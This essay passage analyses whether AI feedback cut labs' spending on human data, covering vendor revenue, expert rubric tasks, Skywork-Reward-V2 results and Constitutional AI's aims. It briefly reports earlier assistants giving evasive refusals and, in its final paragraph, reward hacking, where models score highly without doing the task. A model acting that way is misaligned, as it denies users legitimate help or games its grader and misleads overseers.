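Vendor revenue is an imperfect measure of human work. It leaves out people whom labs employ directly. Cohere, a Canadian developer, dropped Surge in 2023 and took its labeling in-house. Revenue also rises when the same work costs more. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of Labelbox's contractors earn over $90 an hour, and that rates for top experts could soon reach $150 to $250. Some of the money also pays for AI. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include pay for its contractors.

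Even a better count of human work would not show what labs would have spent without AI feedback. If yearly spending with vendors rose by $5 billion between 2024 and 2026, AI judges would have had to replace 500 million human labels a year to save labs as much, even at $10 per label, the high end of Lambert's usual range. Labs are unlikely to have bought that many. Without AI judges, they would probably have bought some more human labels and made do with far less feedback. The savings may therefore be smaller than the growth in vendor revenue.

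The revenue figures also don't separate preference labels, which AI feedback directly replaces, from the tasks, rubrics and environments that the same vendors sell. As a hypothetical example, if preference labels made up half of the $2.1 billion in 2024 and a tenth of $7 billion in 2026, spending on them would have dropped by a third, from $1.05 billion to $700 million, while the vendors' total revenue more than tripled.

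## What human data is bought for now, and whether cost was the main effect

Interviews and price reports give a fair idea of what labs now want from people. In 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Mercor vice-president Chirag Mahapatra recalls that outsourced data work once meant sorting spam and marking stop signs in photographs. Later, workers supplied preference labels for RLHF. Mercor now recruits people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medals to write out solutions and set grading standards.

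### What labs buy

Much of this work goes into reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The supplier has to provide the task, a training environment, and a way to check the result.

硅星人 gives the example of a boss who leaves a one-line request for help arranging a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to search messages, email and a calendar to find out who the person is and which times are free, so the supplier builds a working mailbox, calendar and booking system. A program can confirm that the model sent an email but can't easily check whether the trip is well planned, so an expert breaks that judgment down into a rubric. Some rubrics have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have over 100, which raises the price.

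An AI model can then apply the rubric. This is still AI feedback, but an expert has set the standard for each task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a rubric for a museum curator's request for five mysterious artifacts. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and the rest are broader principles, such as writing clearly. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor told *TIME* that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on its APEX benchmark.

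Barber and Denain asked 18 people at labs and startups about this market for an Epoch AI newsletter. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its agents on. The table converts Chinese prices at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

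| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of a bilingual lawyer's time | $70–$80 | 周 |
| A task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's behavior | ¥1,000–¥3,000 ($150–$440) | 硅星人 |
| One recording of a complete piece of work | About ¥10,000 ($1,500) | 硅星人 |

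Tasks are expensive because of the labor involved. 周 reports that for one set of debugging tasks, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs per task and hid 10 to 20 lines of fault symptoms among them. They also set up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair. Even careful work can produce faulty checks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, after a review of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

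### Whether AI grading replaces people or creates work for them

AI grading can do both on a single task. Suppose a lab pays $1,000 for a legal task with a rubric, and its model attempts the task 64 times in each of five training runs. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes these numbers of attempts and runs. If a lawyer paid $75 an hour spent 15 minutes grading each of the 320 attempts, the grading would take 80 hours and cost $6,000. An AI grader at one cent per attempt would cost $3.20.

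AI grading has replaced 80 hours of a lawyer's work. But the lab might never have bought the task if it had to pay for those hours, so AI grading also makes it more worthwhile to hire the expert who wrote the task.

The new demand has causes besides AI judges. Barber and Denain trace it to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. An ordinary program can grade answers to many of these problems, and labs would probably have wanted more such problems even if AI feedback had never worked.

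Demand for experts also has limits. Lambert's textbook includes a prompt that asks a model to draft 7 to 20 criteria for a science question from a reference answer, so models may take over some of the rubric writing too. 硅星人 reports that labs can turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them, and that buyers have begun to test whether a dataset improves their models. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't just using language models, in which case buyers are paying human prices for some AI-generated data.

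Foody, who runs a company that sells specialized knowledge, writes that demand for it "compounds" as models improve. The growth so far is consistent with this forecast, but it is also consistent with a temporary rush to cover professions that models have not yet learned.

### Cuts to general annotators

The clearest reported cut came in September 2025, when xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team as it reduced its number of generalist "AI tutors", according to a Business Insider report cited in Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). xAI planned to increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, but by June 2026 it had paused hiring for them, according to *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026). The layoffs are consistent with a move from general to expert work, but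 they don't show that AI judges replaced the generalists, and xAI may not have created all the specialist jobs it planned.

Google's raters, many of whom work for the contractor GlobalLogic, are a poor test of the same idea. Google told the *Guardian* that their ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). If that is right, cuts among these raters would mean that Google spends less on human testing, but would be weak evidence of who supplies its training labels.

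General work also continues at lower pay. 周 cites a *Forbes* report that Mercor abruptly ended a project on Meta's short videos in November 2025, then offered some of its workers, who had earned $21 an hour, another project at $16. The first project's Slack group had over 5,000 members at one point. Mercor disputes the report, and Foody says workers knew the project was temporary.

Mercor's total payments don't show how much of the work is general and how much is expert. In May 2026 it was paying over $14 million a week to more than 30,000 active contractors, or roughly $470 per contractor per week. That would buy about six hours of a lawyer's time at $75 an hour, or about 29 hours of work at $16 an hour.

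### How much a little human labeling can add

An experiment at the Chinese company Skywork suggests that a small amount of human labeling can be far more valuable than its share of the data implies. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contained AI-written prompts or answers. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a sample over about nine months. AI judges then labeled more pairs, given similar human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, reward models and AI judges filtered the rest, leaving 26 million pairs in total.

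Human labels cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, well below the dollar or more that Lambert gives as typical. Liu and colleagues say that people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and describe human effort as a couple of percent of the final data. The true share may be lower, because nine months of work at the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week would produce about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. Those labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000, excluding the researchers' own unpaid labeling.

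Liu and colleagues credit this work with most of the improvement in their reward models. When the researchers reversed labels that looked wrong, a reward model trained with human guidance averaged 83.0 on standard benchmarks after eight rounds of labeling, compared with 74.5 for one whose data only AI had checked. The gap was smaller when they removed the suspect pairs instead, with averages of 79.0 and 74.2.

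The human labeling here involved a good deal of AI. Annotators could use search engines and leading AI models, provided they made the final decision themselves. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, while people with AI-written guidance and the full set of tools raised it by 3.2. In another test, filtering by AI judges alone added only 0.1. The results therefore favor people working with AI over either working alone. However, they date from 2025, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models as judges on a large scale, so current judges might close part of the gap.

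Even a small share of human labels can take up much of the budget. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a sample budget of $50,000 evenly between 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 AI labels at five cents each. Half the money would then go to one-eleventh of the labels.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that AI-made data has "largely won" for example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale. For preference labels, academic studies find that AI does about as well as people, but leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This suggests the labs believe human data helps them, but Lambert says nobody has studied whether it gives them finer control over their products. Still, companies that could switch to labels at a hundredth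 of the price have kept paying for human ones, so price can't be their only concern.

### What Anthropic wanted from AI feedback

Anthropic gave four aims for Constitutional AI in 2022, and lowering costs was not one of them. It wanted to use AI to help supervise other AI, since models might come to exceed human ability, and to stop its assistant from giving evasive answers. It also wanted to make the principles behind the assistant's behavior easier to read, and to be able to change them without collecting new human labels. Anthropic did suggest that AI supervision "may be more efficient", and added that it would let people concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight.

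The method replaced human labels for harmlessness only. People made 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more helpful, and a model made 182,831 comparisons, about 57% of the total, of which answer was less harmful. At a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, these labels would cost about $137,000, compared with $318,000 if people had made them all. That saves more than half, but the amount is small for a leading lab. Anthropic also already had human harmlessness labels from earlier work and trained models on them for comparison, so it did not need AI labels to avoid that expense.

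In Constitutional AI as first published, people still provided the labels that taught the model to be helpful, which weakens the criticism that it sped up AI development by making training cheap. That criticism applies better to later work, such as Google's experiments and the open datasets that also used AI judges for helpfulness.

Besides saving money, AI feedback helped Anthropic make its models less evasive. Its earlier crowdworkers had rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that", probably because Anthropic had asked them only about harm. The models trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated them more harmless than models trained on human labels.

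That comparison was not quite fair to human labelers, because Anthropic told crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and the human training labels predated this instruction. People with the new instructions might have produced equally good training labels, but Anthropic would have had to collect them all again. At the Skywork team's pace, 182,831 labels would take 61 to 91 weeks. A large vendor would be much faster, though even the small contract that Lambert describes runs for six weeks.

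With AI feedback, a developer can edit a principle and rerun the labeling. When some of Anthropic's models became too harsh or preachy, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage this, which seemed to help. Sixteen short principles are also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels. But readable principles don't guarantee that the decisions based on them will be easy to understand, and Anthropic warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

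AI labels would still offer speed and control if they cost a dollar each, as much as human ones. At that price, Anthropic would have paid about $183,000 for its harmlessness labels, but it could have changed its principles without waiting for a new round of human work. A rich lab might well pay that much for the speed and control. Small teams would lose most of the benefit, and few developers of any size would buy millions of judgments.

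### Spending the savings on more grading

AI judgments can be cheaper than human labels and still cost a developer about as much in total, because training may use many more of them. Suppose one developer buys 50,000 human labels at $1 each to train a reward model, which costs $50,000, not counting compute. A second developer skips the reward model and has an AI grader score every answer during training. With 80,000 prompts and 64 answers to each, the grader scores 5.12 million answers, which costs $51,200 at one cent per answer.

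People would have charged $5.12 million to grade the same answers at a dollar each, 100 times what the AI cost. But the first developer bought only 50,000 human labels and used a reward model to grade the remaining answers. The second developer could have saved money by buying 50,000 AI labels for $500. Instead, it spent about as much as the first on a grader that can apply a different rubric to every prompt.

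The total cost depends heavily on which model does the grading. At the 2026 prices above, grading one answer with an 830-token prompt and 3,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 0.16 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 12.7 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. Grading all 5.12 million answers would cost about $8,000 with Luna and $650,000 with Fable. A developer that uses a top model with long reasoning could therefore spend 13 times as much as the one that paid people.

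On long tasks, either amount is small next to the other costs. Mechanize assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so computing costs $480 for 64 attempts at one task and $38.4 million for a run of 80,000 tasks. Buying the tasks at $200 each, the bottom of the usual range, would add $16 million. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in making them look cheap beside computing. Labs also probably pay less than $15 per million tokens to run their own models. But even if computing cost a tenth as much, the tasks and computing would together cost about $20 million, so reducing a $51,200 grading bill would save comparatively little.

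Those who think AI feedback cut costs have a good reply. The second developer gets over 100 times as many judgments from a paid judge as the first for nearly the same money. If the extra judgments produce a better model, the developer could have matched the old quality for less but chose to spend the savings on a better model. In that case, the cost of a given level of quality has fallen, even though the total bill has not.

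This reply depends on the extra grading being useful. Lambert reports that training with rubrics has meaningfully improved areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality. But adding more data can do little by itself. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their initial data, the reward model barely improved. With about 290,000 carefully selected pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

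More grading also gives a model more chances to learn the grader's mistakes. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality in a training environment is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Anthropic saw a mild version in 2022, when models that had trained for too long answered most hostile prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for."
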